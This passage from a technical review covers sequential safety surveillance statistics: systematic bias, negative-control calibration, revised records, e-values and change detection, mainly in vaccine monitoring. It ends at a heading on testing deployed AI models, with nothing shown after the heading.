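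Trees with crossed categories already exist in other fields. The software package *Tree-Spatial Scan Statistic for Cluster Detection* includes a tree of Chicago crimes by type, description and location, with 2,841 nodes, and a tree of London road collisions by lighting, road and junction, with 81 nodes. Li and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, none of which scanned AI incidents. But they searched medical databases, where such a scan would be unlikely to appear, so a developer or regulator may have built and scanned a tree of AI incidents that the review missed.

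## Bias and revised data in health surveillance, 2009–2026

The critical values in the earlier sections limit false alarms from chance only if the expected count is right. Suppose a vaccine is harmless and the illness is 10% more common than the analysts believe. Cases then accumulate as they would if the vaccine raised the risk by 10%, and the test statistic slowly rises. With a critical value of 4.5, the rule of thumb for the delay predicts an alarm after about 930 expected events.

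This false alarm becomes more likely as more data come in. The count has about a 2% chance of being above the threshold at 100 expected events, 54% at 1,000 and 92% at 2,000. An error of 10% would hardly matter in the running example, because the illness is so rare that 930 expected events would take 36 years to accumulate. For an illness 100 times as common, they would take 19 weeks.

A systematic error does not shrink as data accumulate. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with simulated people who have one unmeasured trait. The trait makes them somewhat more likely both to receive a treatment and to fall ill, while the treatment has no effect on the illness. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around a relative risk of about 1.17, according to the paper's formulas, although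 the true value is 1.

### What each comparator leaves uncontrolled

The size of the error depends largely on where the expected count comes from. Of the 18 vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, 14 used historical rates from the same database, 8 used people observed over the same period as the vaccinated group, and some used both.

Historical rates are available from the first day of monitoring, and several years of records give a stable rate even for a rare illness. But comparisons with them are misleading when the recorded rate changes for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. The Vaccine Safety Datalink had this problem when it first tried rapid surveillance on old records. Davis describes a comparison of seizures after two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Studies before approval had led the researchers to expect fewer seizures with the newer,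 acellular vaccine than with the older, whole-cell one, but the test indicated more. Recorded seizures had been rising over the years, probably because the health plans were collecting data more thoroughly, and the newer vaccine was in use when more seizures were being recorded. A stricter critical value could not have corrected for this trend, but once the researchers adjusted for it, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

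Rates can change considerably from one year to the next. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, retrospectively ran monthly tests on the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. Among Koreans aged 18 to 39, recorded myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, rose 42% before the pandemic and the vaccines, from 1.93 cases per 100,000 person-years in 2018 to 2.75 in 2019.

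Jeong and colleagues used the lower year as their baseline to make the test more sensitive. They also tested whether the relative risk exceeded a margin above 1, which their published statistics imply was 1.5. A margin of 1.5 allows for an expected count that is too low by a third, but a vaccine that raises the risk by 30% will seldom cause an alarm. The margin made little difference in this case, because the first myocarditis alarms in that age group came at relative risks of about 7 and 9, far too high for a 42% error in the baseline to explain.

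A concurrent comparator is a group observed during the same months, so it shares any trend in diagnosis or recording. Its weakness is that people who receive a vaccine differ from people who don't. *Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (2018) discusses children who received either a five-in-one vaccine or other vaccines against some of the same diseases. It suggests that parents who seek medical care more readily may choose differently between the vaccines, and may also be more likely to take a feverish child to a doctor. Health records contain no direct measure of that readiness.

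Unvaccinated people pose a further difficulty because they have no vaccination date from which to start counting. Analysts can start from a day the person visited a doctor or from a random day. Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022) found in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* that this choice alone determined whether the design overestimated or underestimated the risk.

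A self-controlled design cancels out anything constant about the person, including genes, chronic illness and a habit of visiting doctors. Analysts need to adjust separately for season and age because these change over time. People tend to put off a vaccination when they are seriously ill, so illness is unusually rare in the weeks just before the dose. Using those weeks for comparison would make a harmless vaccine appear to cause illness, so many analysts leave out the 30 days before the dose.

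In 2022, Schuemie and colleagues compared 25 variants of these designs and of the case-control design, which starts from people with the illness and looks back at their vaccinations. They applied the variants to six groups of vaccines in four US databases and counted alarms for outcomes that the vaccines do not cause. Most variants raised far too many of these false alarms, and adjusting for age and sex was not enough to prevent this.

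### Measuring the error with negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the product is believed not to affect. If a surveillance system finds that a flu vaccine "causes" bruised toes, the finding must come from chance or systematic error. Empirical calibration uses many such outcomes to estimate how large the systematic error tends to be:

1. Analysts choose a large set of negative controls, typically 50 to 100. Schuemie and colleagues used 93, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. They looked for outcomes about as common and as severe as suspected vaccine harms, and clinicians reviewed the list.
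2. They estimate the relative risk for every control, using the same design and data as for the suspected harm. The true value is 1 each time.
3. They work out how much of the scatter in these estimates random error can explain. They attribute the rest to systematic error and fit a normal distribution to it on the logarithmic scale, with mean *b* and standard deviation *τ*.
4. They compare the estimate for the suspected harm with this distribution instead of with a relative risk of exactly 1.

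For a single test, the last step replaces the usual z statistic, ln(R)/*s*, with

z = (ln(R) − b) / √(s² + τ²)

where R is the estimated relative risk and *s* is the standard error of its logarithm.

Suppose that *b* and *τ* are both 0.2, so the typical estimate is 22% too high and the error varies considerably between outcomes. An estimated relative risk of 1.8 with a standard error of 0.2 has an ordinary z of 2.94 and a one-sided p-value of 0.16%. Calibration lowers the z to 1.37 and raises the p-value to 8.5%.

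For repeated looks, analysts adjust the critical value of the maximized test for systematic error. They simulate many periods of surveillance for a harmless product. In an ordinary simulation, the counts follow a Poisson distribution around the expected count. The calibrated version also multiplies the expected count by a systematic error drawn from the fitted distribution. The critical value is the level that the highest statistic exceeds in only 5% of the simulations. Because the negative controls also gain data over time, the analysts refit the distribution and recalculate the critical value at each look.

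Schuemie and colleagues tried this on US health records from the 2009–2010 season, when a vaccine against pandemic H1N1 influenza was in use. They looked at each negative control once a month for nine months, counting cases in the 28 days after vaccination. The historical comparator was the 28 days after a randomly chosen doctor's visit in the previous season, adjusted for age and sex. The self-controlled comparator was the rest of the same person's season, excluding the month before vaccination. To calibrate the test for each control, they fitted the distribution to all the others.

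| Correction | False alarms, historical comparator | False alarms, self-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Maximized test only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With the historical comparator, the maximized test alone eliminated nine of the 26 false alarms, calibration alone eliminated 16, and the two together eliminated 21. The self-controlled design had few false alarms even without either method. Its four rates represent two to five of the 93 outcomes, so the differences between them mean little. The final 5.4% for the historical comparator is also imprecise, since five alarms among 93 outcomes are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 12%, but the fall from 26 alarms to five is too large to be due to chance.

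By the end of the nine months, the analyses using the historical comparator had averaged only 8.5 cases per outcome. A 10% error would seldom cause an alarm with so few cases, so many of the errors must have been much larger. Schuemie and colleagues say they would not have guessed this, because they had adjusted for age and sex and chosen the comparison period carefully. They also argue that investigators generally underestimate the bias in their own studies, which is why they prefer to measure it.

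### The cost in power

Calibration makes real harms harder to detect because, in the formula for z, *s* shrinks towards zero as data accumulate but *τ* does not. In the example with *b* and *τ* equal to 0.2, an apparent relative risk below 1.70 cannot reach the 5% level even with unlimited data. If the vaccine raised the risk by 30% and the systematic error was average, the estimate would settle at about 1.59, and the test would probably never raise an alarm.

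This loss reflects a limit of the data, since a relative risk of 1.59 is not unusual among outcomes that the vaccine does not cause. The remedy is a design with less systematic error. In simulations with ten looks, Schuemie and colleagues found that calibration often reduced power when there was systematic error to correct, but had almost no effect on power when there was none.

The H1N1 data cannot show how much calibration reduces power in practice, because they include no harms of known size. Well-established vaccine harms are rare, nobody knows their exact size, and doctors take precautions against them that alter the records. The 2022 comparison worked around this by multiplying each negative control's estimated relative risk by 1.5, 2 or 4, as if the vaccine had raised the risk by that much. This assumes the systematic error stays the same when the true risk is higher. After calibration,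 the self-controlled case series detected small risks soonest, and the historical comparator did well for large ones. Schuemie and colleagues had planned to report how long each design took to detect 80% of these artificial harms. Almost no design reached 80% within the study period, so they reported the time to 50% instead.

### Whether the controls share the bias

Calibration assumes exchangeability, which here means that the systematic error for the suspected harm comes from the same distribution as the errors for the negative controls. Critics doubt this because a negative control such as a bruised toe and a suspected harm such as Guillain-Barré syndrome have different causes, affect different people and are recorded in different ways.

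*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two definitions of a negative control that underlie the dispute. Under the older definition, a control must share the sources of bias that affect the outcome of interest, so one well-chosen control can reveal a specific problem. For calibration, analysts require only that the product does not cause the control, and they rely on many controls to represent the range of possible biases. The paper reports a 2016 critique by Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who showed that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones if the controls do not represent the relevant bias.

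In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) tested the related method for calibrating confidence intervals. They simulated studies of 50,000 people under several kinds of bias, usually with five negative controls. Calibration worked best when an unmeasured confounder also affected the controls, and brought only small improvements when the confounder affected the outcome of interest alone.

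Schuemie and colleagues concede that exchangeability is "a leap of faith", but argue that an uncalibrated test requires a larger one because it assumes that the systematic error is exactly zero. They use the same vaccine for all the controls, so any bias in who gets vaccinated is likely to affect many of them. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, an earlier paper from the same line of work, adds that the error for the suspected harm only has to come from the same distribution as the errors for the controls, and need not equal the error for any one of them.

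The reply makes a persuasive case against doing nothing, because the H1N1 results show that a system without calibration can raise several times as many false alarms as intended. But the test was whether negative controls resemble one another, so the results don't settle whether calibration is right for a particular suspected harm. Suspected harms differ from negative controls in at least one important way, because they can attract publicity. Jeong and colleagues note that most Korean myocarditis diagnoses came after reports from abroad had linked the condition to the vaccines, and that doctors may have begun to record similar illnesses as myocarditis. Publicity of this kind doesn't affect the diagnosis of a negative control such as bruised toes. The Korean study's one negative control, an inflammation of pouches in the colon, raised no alarm, but it could not have revealed this bias.

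Negative controls are also poor at revealing errors that hide a harm. If records miss half the vaccinations at random, estimates for real harms move towards 1, but estimates for negative controls stay at 1, so they don't reveal the error.

### Bayesian surveillance

Bu, Schuemie and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian safety surveillance with adaptive bias correction*, use negative controls in a Bayesian test. They fit one statistical model to the controls and the suspected harm together. The model estimates a probability distribution for the systematic error from the controls, then subtracts that error from the vaccine's apparent effect to get a distribution for the real effect. At each look, the analysts update the probability that the vaccine increases the risk, and they raise an alarm if it passes a threshold such as 95%. They do not have to fix the timing or number of looks in advance.

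Bu and colleagues compared this Bayesian method with the uncalibrated maximized test in six US databases covering more than 360 million patients. The maximized test raised false alarms for about 27% of negative controls and the Bayesian method for about 5%. When they set both methods to the same false alarm rate, the Bayesian method had more power.

The 5% rate was measured for these vaccines and databases, and the method does not guarantee it elsewhere. Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations showed that a Bayesian threshold that looks strict can still produce many false alarms after 20 looks. Analysts would therefore need to check the threshold against negative controls in their own data. The comparison is also uneven because the Bayesian method had both of its corrections, while the maximized test had only one. A fairer comparison would use the calibrated maximized test, which reduced false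 alarms to about the same level in the H1N1 study.

Negative controls can also help with voluntary reports, where publicity inflates the counts for all events. *Non-parametric Bayesian mixture model to study adverse events of COVID-19 vaccines* (2023) uses 36 controls from the US reporting system. Over-reporting pushes the controls' reporting odds ratios above 1, so the model is used to find events whose ratios exceed those of all 36.

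### Records that change after a look

All of these tests also assume that the data from earlier looks stay the same. Health records are often incomplete at first, and some later turn out to be wrong.

Late records make a product look safer than it is. If only 60% of cases have reached the database, a doubled risk appears as a relative risk of 1.2. Gandhi and colleagues note that some studies in the Vaccine Safety Datalink have waited 12 weeks for late records to arrive. In the running example, the maximized test with a 40-week limit takes 14 weeks on average to detect a doubled risk, so a 12-week wait would nearly double the time to detection. Jeong and colleagues avoided the wait by estimating from past claims what share of cases would have arrived by each look and multiplying the expected count by that share.

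Corrections to existing records are harder to handle, because an alarm may already have depended on the original records. A doctor may revise a diagnosis, or an audit may remove it. In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro give an example with two looks at the data. Days 1–28 after vaccination are the risk window, and days 29–84 are the control window. If the vaccine is harmless, each case has a one-in-three chance of falling in the risk window. The analysts allot 2.5 percentage points of alpha to each look.

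Four cases have occurred by the first look. The chance that all four fall in the risk window is (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%, which is within the allowance. The chance that at least three do is 11.1%, which exceeds the allowance, so an alarm requires all four. If there is no alarm and three more cases occur by the second look, an alarm requires five of the seven. The probability of a false alarm across both looks is 4.9%.

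Suppose that all four early cases were recorded in the risk window and the analysts raised an alarm, but one case later turns out to belong in the control window. The correct count was three cases out of four. A rule that raised an alarm on that count would have a false-alarm probability of 11.1% at the first look alone, more than twice the allowance for the whole study.

Analysts have usually handled revisions by freezing the data at each look, even if they later find mistakes, or by restarting the alpha spending as if they had used none. Silva and Maro instead propose setting a margin in advance for the number of cases that could turn out to be wrong. The analysts raise the thresholds enough to keep the false-alarm probability at 5% even if that many are wrong, then lengthen surveillance to recover the lost power. In the simplest case, a margin of two means every alarm requires two more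 events.

In the Poisson version, the margin covers only cases that later disappear from the data, since analysts can add missed cases at the next look. Silva and Maro simulated surveillance with one expected event per look and at least 90% power to detect a doubled risk. The table below shows their results with no margin and with a margin of three. The last two columns give the average number of events at the time of the alarm when the vaccine doubles the risk.

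| Wrongly added events | False alarms, no margin | False alarms, margin of three | Events at the alarm, no margin | Events at the alarm, margin of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 1.4% | 16.1 | 23.4 |
| 1 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 14.1 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 2.8% | 13.1 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 17.0% | 4.7% | 12.5 | 16.8 |

Without the margin, three wrong cases more than triple the false-alarm probability. The margin keeps that probability below 5%, but delays the alarm by about seven events if all the records turn out to be correct. In the running example, where a doubled risk produces one event a week, the delay is about seven weeks. For two-group comparisons, each extra event of margin delays the alarm by about nine events, counting both groups.

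Silva and Maro's one real dataset shows the drawback of adding a margin to the alarm threshold better than it shows the benefit. The researchers extracted data on a product with a known harm twice, several months apart, covering the same period. The first extract had 16 cases in the treated group and four in the comparison group, just enough for an alarm. The second had one fewer comparison case, which made the evidence of harm slightly stronger. A margin of one would have raised the threshold to 17 and postponed a correct alarm to a later look.

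The margin is useful where past data show that cases often disappear or change groups. Analysts can measure this by repeatedly extracting data for the same period and counting the changes. The margin does not protect against a wrong baseline. If the true rate is 10% above the expected rate, the excess grows with the expected count, from 10 events at 100 expected to 93 at 930, and eventually exceeds any fixed margin.

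### What became of the alarms

Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) report in *Active surveillance for adverse events* that the Vaccine Safety Datalink raised ten alarms over three years while monitoring five vaccines, with five to seven outcomes for each. Nine of the alarms proved spurious. The other, for seizures after the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine, changed national policy on that vaccine. *Measles-mumps-rubella-varicella combination vaccine and the risk of febrile seizures* (2010) confirmed the risk, finding one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses.

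Chance can explain only a small part of this record. Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 combinations, and at 5% each they should produce one or two false alarms. The network tested some combinations against more than one comparator, but it would have needed about 180 tests to expect nine. Yih and colleagues list the other causes:

- imprecise background rates
- changes over time in the true rate of an illness or in how doctors coded it
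- other confounding
- unsuitable comparison groups
- wrong diagnosis codes

They corrected some of these problems and consider others unavoidable. They investigated each alarm by checking how long after vaccination the cases occurred, adjusting for confounders and reading patients' charts.

More recent studies often don't evaluate alarms further. This was true of 12 of the 18 that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, and the review doesn't count how many alarms were upheld in the other six. Follow-up is even rarer for voluntary reports. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* traced 56 suspected drug reactions from such reports and found no study that confirmed any of them, while a later study contradicted one.

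The Korean tests did better, though they covered outcomes that regulators elsewhere already suspected. They raised 21 alarms for myocarditis and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) across different ages, doses and types of vaccine. Two of the anaphylaxis alarms disappeared when Jeong and colleagues adjusted for the season. The first myocarditis alarm came on 30 September 2021, five and a half months before the Korean authorities accepted that mRNA vaccines could cause the condition. Publicity about warnings from abroad may have inflated the number of diagnoses, so the test might have taken longer to raise an alarm without those warnings. The alarms for myocarditis after a protein-based vaccine came in June 2022, six months before official recognition, but each was based on only two cases.

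## Tests with no planned end, 2011–2026

The maximized test and the group sequential designs all need a planned end. Once µ reaches the surveillance limit without an alarm, further testing would raise the false-alarm probability above 5%, but the vaccine may stay in use for decades.

In *The Safe Logrank Test*, Ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) point out that a trial with a promising but inconclusive result cannot simply recruit more patients, because it has already used its whole alpha. Some trials have no natural end. Sokolova and Sokolov mention REMAP-CAP, a trial of pneumonia treatments that turned to COVID-19 within two days of the World Health Organization's pandemic declaration and eventually randomized over 24,000 patients.

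Wald's test could run indefinitely without its lower boundary, but analysts have to guess r. The maximized test does not require that guess, but it needs a planned end. The tests in this section require neither, though statisticians disagree about how much power they lose as a result.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

A gambler who thinks the vaccine doubles the risk could bet on each week's count, at odds that would be fair if the vaccine were harmless. In the running example, half an event is expected each week, and the payoff is the likelihood ratio for r = 2. A week with no events multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.61, one event multiplies it by 1.21, two by 2.43 and three by 4.85. If the vaccine is harmless, these counts have probabilities of about 61%, 30%, 8% and 1%, and the payoff averages exactly 1. The gambler can then expect no profit, so a large profit is evidence of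 harm.

An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An e-process is a version updated as data arrive, such as the gambler's wealth. It starts at 1, and its average under the null is still at most 1 when the analysts choose when to stop, as long as they use only the data seen so far to decide. The French mathematician Jean Ville studied such wealth processes in his 1939 thesis, but the modern theory of testing with them dates mostly from 2011 onwards, and the name "e-variable" dates from 2019.

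Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, and that this happens with probability p. The average wealth under this rule is at least 20p and cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 5%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as an extension over time of Markov's inequality, which gives the same bound at a single moment. The analysts can therefore check the data every hour or once a year, without deciding in advance when to stop.

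Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated two-group studies with no real difference between the groups and 100 looks at the data in each study. An e-value procedure raised a false alarm in only 2.2% of the studies.

Ter Schure and colleagues also carry wealth over from one study to the next by multiplying the e-values of successive trials. The false-alarm guarantee still holds even if investigators ran the second trial only because the first looked promising.

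An e-value can also support a decision that nobody planned. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, considers three actions that cause losses of 20, 100 and 500 units if the null hypothesis is true, and a decision-maker who wants the expected loss in that case to be at most 1 unit. If the decision-maker matches the actions to significance levels of 5%, 1% and 0.2% and takes the most drastic one whose level the p-value meets, the expected loss is 2.6 units. Taking the most drastic action whose loss is no greater than the e-value keeps the expected loss at or below 1 unit, even if the set of available actions depended on the data. A regulator could use wealth in this way to choose between a warning and a withdrawal. Grünwald adds that for many standard problems nobody has yet worked out a good e-value.

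### The Poisson case

A gambler who doesn't know R can split the initial stake among many bettors, each betting on one value of R. Their total wealth is then the average of their likelihood ratios, weighted by their stakes. An average of fair bets is also fair, so Ville's inequality applies. The maximized test in effect picks the richest bettor afterwards, which no gambler could have done in advance, so it needs a special critical value and a limit.

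For Poisson counts, a convenient choice of stakes is the Gamma(1,1) distribution, which gives each R a weight of e^(−R). Averaging the likelihood ratio R^c e^(−(R−1)µ) over these weights gives

wealth = e^µ · c! / (1 + µ)^(c+1)

This is a special case of a formula in Lindon and Kallus (2024), *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*. At week 8, when µ is 4, the wealth is 4.1 with ten events, 8.9 with eleven and 21.4 with twelve. With a threshold of 20, the test raises the alarm at the twelfth event, one event later than the maximized test at T = 20.

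This form tests whether R is exactly 1, and 63% of the stakes are on values below 1. If no cases at all occurred, the wealth would pass 20 in week 10, because the vaccine would appear to prevent the illness. A safety monitor has no use for those bets. Analysts can instead put all the weight on R above 1, a truncation that *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) works out for this family of weights. The wealth becomes

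e · (e^µ · c! / (1 + µ)^(c+1)) · P(N ≤ c)

where N is a Poisson count with mean 1 + µ. When there are clearly too many events, the last factor is close to 1, so the one-sided wealth is about 2.7 times the two-sided wealth. Its guarantee also covers a vaccine that lowers the risk.

The table shows how many events each test needs for an alarm.

| Expected events (week) | Maximized test, T = 20 | E-process, any R | E-process, R above 1 |
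|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 (4) | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 (8) | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 (20) | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| 20 (40) | 34 | 36 | 34 |

The one-sided e-process needs at most one extra event at these points, and it can continue after week 40. If counts exactly matched their averages, it would detect a doubled risk at about week 20. The maximized test would detect it at week 19 with T = 20 and week 21 with T = 200. For R = 1.5, the e-process would take about 78 weeks, compared with 75 for the maximized test with T = 200.

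The gap widens slowly as data accumulate. At 1,000 expected events, the one-sided e-process needs 1,108 events to signal and a maximized test with T = 1,000 needs 1,095. So for this kind of surveillance, a test with no planned end needs very few extra events, at least with these weights. Weights concentrated on very large risks would perform worse for small ones.

### Confidence sequences

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look at the data, with at least a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. For an ordinary 95% confidence interval, that probability applies to a single look only. Analysts build the sequence by running the test against every possible value and, at each look, keeping the values that the test has not rejected.

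With eleven events at week 8, the confidence sequence from Lindon and Kallus's formula puts the relative risk between 0.87 and 6.1. The ordinary interval is 1.4 to 4.9, which would appear to show that the vaccine raises the risk. A twelfth event shifts the confidence sequence to 1.01 to 6.4, which excludes 1, and also takes the wealth past 20.

Lindon and Kallus, who work at Netflix, developed the method for software updates. In one experiment on Android phones and tablets, a streaming company gave some users rewritten code meant to speed up playback. A bug in the code made playback crash, and these users began calling customer support. The number of calls varies a good deal with the time of day and with outages, but these affect both groups alike, so the test compares the two groups' calls. It detected the difference almost immediately. The company now uses the method for all its running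 experiments of this type.

### Detecting a change at an unknown time

An e-process that starts at launch is slow to detect a late change, like other tests based on cumulative counts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new e-process at every time step and either add them all up or take the largest. Taking the largest gives a generalized form of Page's cumulative sum. For likelihood ratios the sum, M, is just as easy to update:

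new M = L · (old M + 1)

where L is the latest week's payoff and the added 1 is the stake of the newest gambler. If M is 10 and two events occur in a week, it rises to 11 × 2.43, or about 27.

The guarantee concerns the average run length, which is the mean number of weeks to a false alarm. Without a change, each e-process averages at most 1, so after n weeks the sum of n of them averages at most n. The alarm is raised only when the sum reaches the threshold, so the average run length is at least as large as the threshold. A threshold of 416 therefore guarantees an average of at least 416 weeks, or eight years, between false alarms, without simulation. If the risk doubles and one event occurs every week, the sum reaches 416 within 23 weeks, even from zero.

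The cumulative sum with h = 4 had about the same run length and a mean delay of 17 weeks, but that threshold depended on knowing the Poisson model was right. E-detectors need much weaker assumptions. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), they are the first methods with a proven average run length for many problems in which analysts cannot specify the data's distribution. Shin and colleagues applied one to the points margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average had been −1 or lower. With a run length of at least 1,000 games, it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

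Analysts can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by giving successive gamblers smaller and smaller stakes that add up to no more than 1. The alarm then takes longer if the product is older when its risk rises. Suppose the gambler who starts in week k receives 1/(k(k + 1)), and the threshold is 20. If the risk doubles at launch and one event occurs a week, the alarm comes after about 17 weeks. If it doubles in the tenth year, the newest gamblers start with less than four millionths of a unit, and the alarm takes roughly 70 weeks. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes the same trade-off. For a product with no planned withdrawal date, a long average run length seems the more useful guarantee.

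### Where the unused alpha goes

Patra and Jha's procedure was allowed 5% false alarms and produced 2.2%. De la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for such differences exactly. In one of their examples, the test bets that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, when the null hypothesis is 50%. After 150 tosses with a threshold of 20, the 5 percentage points of alpha divide as follows:

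- 2.95 points are actual false alarms.
- 1.80 points belong to runs that have not reached 20 but still hold some wealth.
- 0.25 points are lost to overshoot, because wealth moves in jumps and usually lands above 20.

The analysts give up the 1.80 points so that they can continue the test. If they commit to stopping at 150 tosses, they can lower the threshold to 13.15. This raises the false-alarm probability to 4.99% and the power from 64% to 71%, but the guarantee no longer holds after the 150th toss.

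Even tests with no planned end lose efficiency to overshoot, and *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) shows that they can almost always be improved by avoiding it. De la Peña and colleagues give an example that tests for a 25% increase in the mean waiting time between events. A threshold of 16 gives a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, and lowering the threshold from 20 to 16 reduces the average sample size by 6.9%.

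The Poisson test also overshoots its threshold. Lindon and Kallus give its false-alarm probability as exactly α, but the wealth in the vaccine example jumps from 8.9 to 21.4 at the twelfth event, so the true probability must be somewhat lower than α.

### How much power an open end costs

The largest published losses of power come from comparisons with a test that is run only once. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, simulated a one-sided test of an average with a true effect of 0.13 standard deviations. The ordinary test had power 0.90 with 500 observations. With up to 510 observations, their own sequential test had power 0.91 and an e-process had 0.44. They argue that e-processes often need nearly twice the sample to match an ordinary test.

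In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) report a very similar case with 100 observations and an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The ordinary test had 91% power. A likelihood-ratio test given the true effect in advance had 79%, and one that estimated the effect from the data had 47%.

The two cases are almost the same problem, since the expected z at the end is about 3 in both. In Holmes and Walker's case, an e-process designed for an effect of exactly 0.13 would have about 80% power, by the standard formula for Brownian motion. Their figure of 0.44 therefore seems to reflect mainly a poor match between the bets and the true effect, and only partly the lack of a planned end. The loss is still real, because the ordinary one-sided test can be used without knowing the effect, but 0.44 is a poor estimate of what a well-chosen e-process would lose.

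Comparisons with other sequential tests are kinder:

- Ter Schure and colleagues compared their test, an e-process version of the log-rank test for the timing of events, with alpha spending. It rejects in much the same region as O'Brien–Fleming spending. It needs a larger planned maximum, but the average sample is competitive because many trials stop early. By continuing for as long as necessary, it can reach 100% power.
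- Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, test whether an exposure is related to an outcome among people with the same characteristics. Their method requires knowing how likely each person was to be exposed, as in a randomized trial. In simulations its power was competitive with both sequential and single-look tests.
- Sokolova and Sokolov's e-process had less power than a group sequential design with 20 looks, but both used about 140 patients per arm on average when the treatment worked. Under continuous monitoring the e-process had the greater power.

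The similarity to O'Brien–Fleming boundaries has both benefits and drawbacks for safety work. When the whole stake is on one modest effect, evidence accumulates slowly, even if the real effect is huge. Spreading the stakes over many values of R, as in the Poisson example, gives a faster alarm for large risks.

### Following the planned test

Koning and van Meer argue that it is possible to look at the data early without reducing power. Their method takes an ordinary test with a planned end and tracks the probability that it will reject the null hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming that the hypothesis holds from now on. This probability starts at α and ends at 0 or 1. Dividing it by α gives an e-process that agrees with the ordinary test at the planned end.

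The word "free" needs some qualification. In their example, the probability passes 99.9% after 77 of 100 observations, but the test does not formally reject until the hundredth because an extreme last value could still reverse the result.

Holmes and Walker stop a test as soon as the predicted probability passes a threshold, which they calibrate by simulation. This reduces power by about half a percentage point, or requires about 2% more observations at most. With a planned sample of 500 and an effect of 0.13, the test stopped after 384 observations on average. They also replayed part of the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin in 19,397 patients, and found that their test would have stopped after 7 months of a 15-month period. The method needs a maximum sample size and a null hypothesis that the analysts can simulate.

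The predictive rule also reacts slowly to a large early harm. Suppose the vaccine analysts plan one test at week 40, with an alarm at 29 events and a false-alarm probability of 3.4%. Ville's inequality lets them stop early, within a total alpha of 5%, whenever the predicted probability of that alarm reaches 69%. Simulation might allow a slightly lower threshold. Stopping at week 8 requires 15 events under this rule and 11 under the one-sided e-process. If the vaccine quadruples the risk, the chance of having enough events by then is 63% with the predictive rule and 92% with the e-process. The planned test has 97% power to detect a doubled risk, but it gains that power by making early stopping difficult.

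### The same mathematics with different aims

Trialists had their own flexible method, the adaptive design, long before e-values. Investigators look at the data partway through the trial and may then change the sample size or even the test. They must fix in advance a conditional error function, which uses the early data to set the significance level allowed for the rest of the trial. Under the null hypothesis, that level must average at most α.

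*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) proves that the two methods are formally equivalent. Dividing the conditional level by α gives an e-value, and multiplying wealth by α gives a conditional level, capped at 100%.

In the vaccine example, eleven events at week 8 gave a two-sided wealth of 8.9, which is not enough for an alarm. Multiplying this wealth by 5% gives the level allowed for a fresh test of new data, 44.6%. If the analysts decide to monitor for eight more weeks and then stop for good, five new events are enough for an alarm, because the probability of five or more by chance alone is 37%, which is below that level. If they keep the e-process running instead, they need eight new events by the same date. With a doubled risk, the chance of reaching five is 90% and the chance of reaching eight is 55%.

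The first plan bets all its wealth on one final test. If only four events occur, that wealth falls to zero and monitoring ends, whereas the e-process would still have wealth left to bet. Brannath and Fischer conclude that a test cannot both use all its alpha and keep the option to continue.

Critics of e-processes are therefore right about a trial with a fixed budget and a known final date. Such a trial gains nothing from the option to continue, and a group sequential or predictive design will have more power. The objection is much weaker for a product that stays on the market, because the realistic alternative is another continuous test. That test already trades some power for speed, and in the Poisson table the e-process needs about one more event. E-processes are also safer when nobody can say how often the analysts will look or how long the data will keep coming.

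A wrong baseline is a bigger problem when a test has no planned end. Lindon and Kallus prove that their test will eventually detect any lasting difference from the expected rate, however small. In the earlier example, where the vaccine is harmless but the background rate is 10% higher than expected, the one-sided e-process will raise an alarm after about 1,170 expected events if counts match their averages. A maximized test with a limit below that number would probably have ended first. A margin like the one in the Korean tests would make such alarms rare if it is at least as large as the error in the baseline.

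## Sequential tests on deployed AI models, 2021–2026

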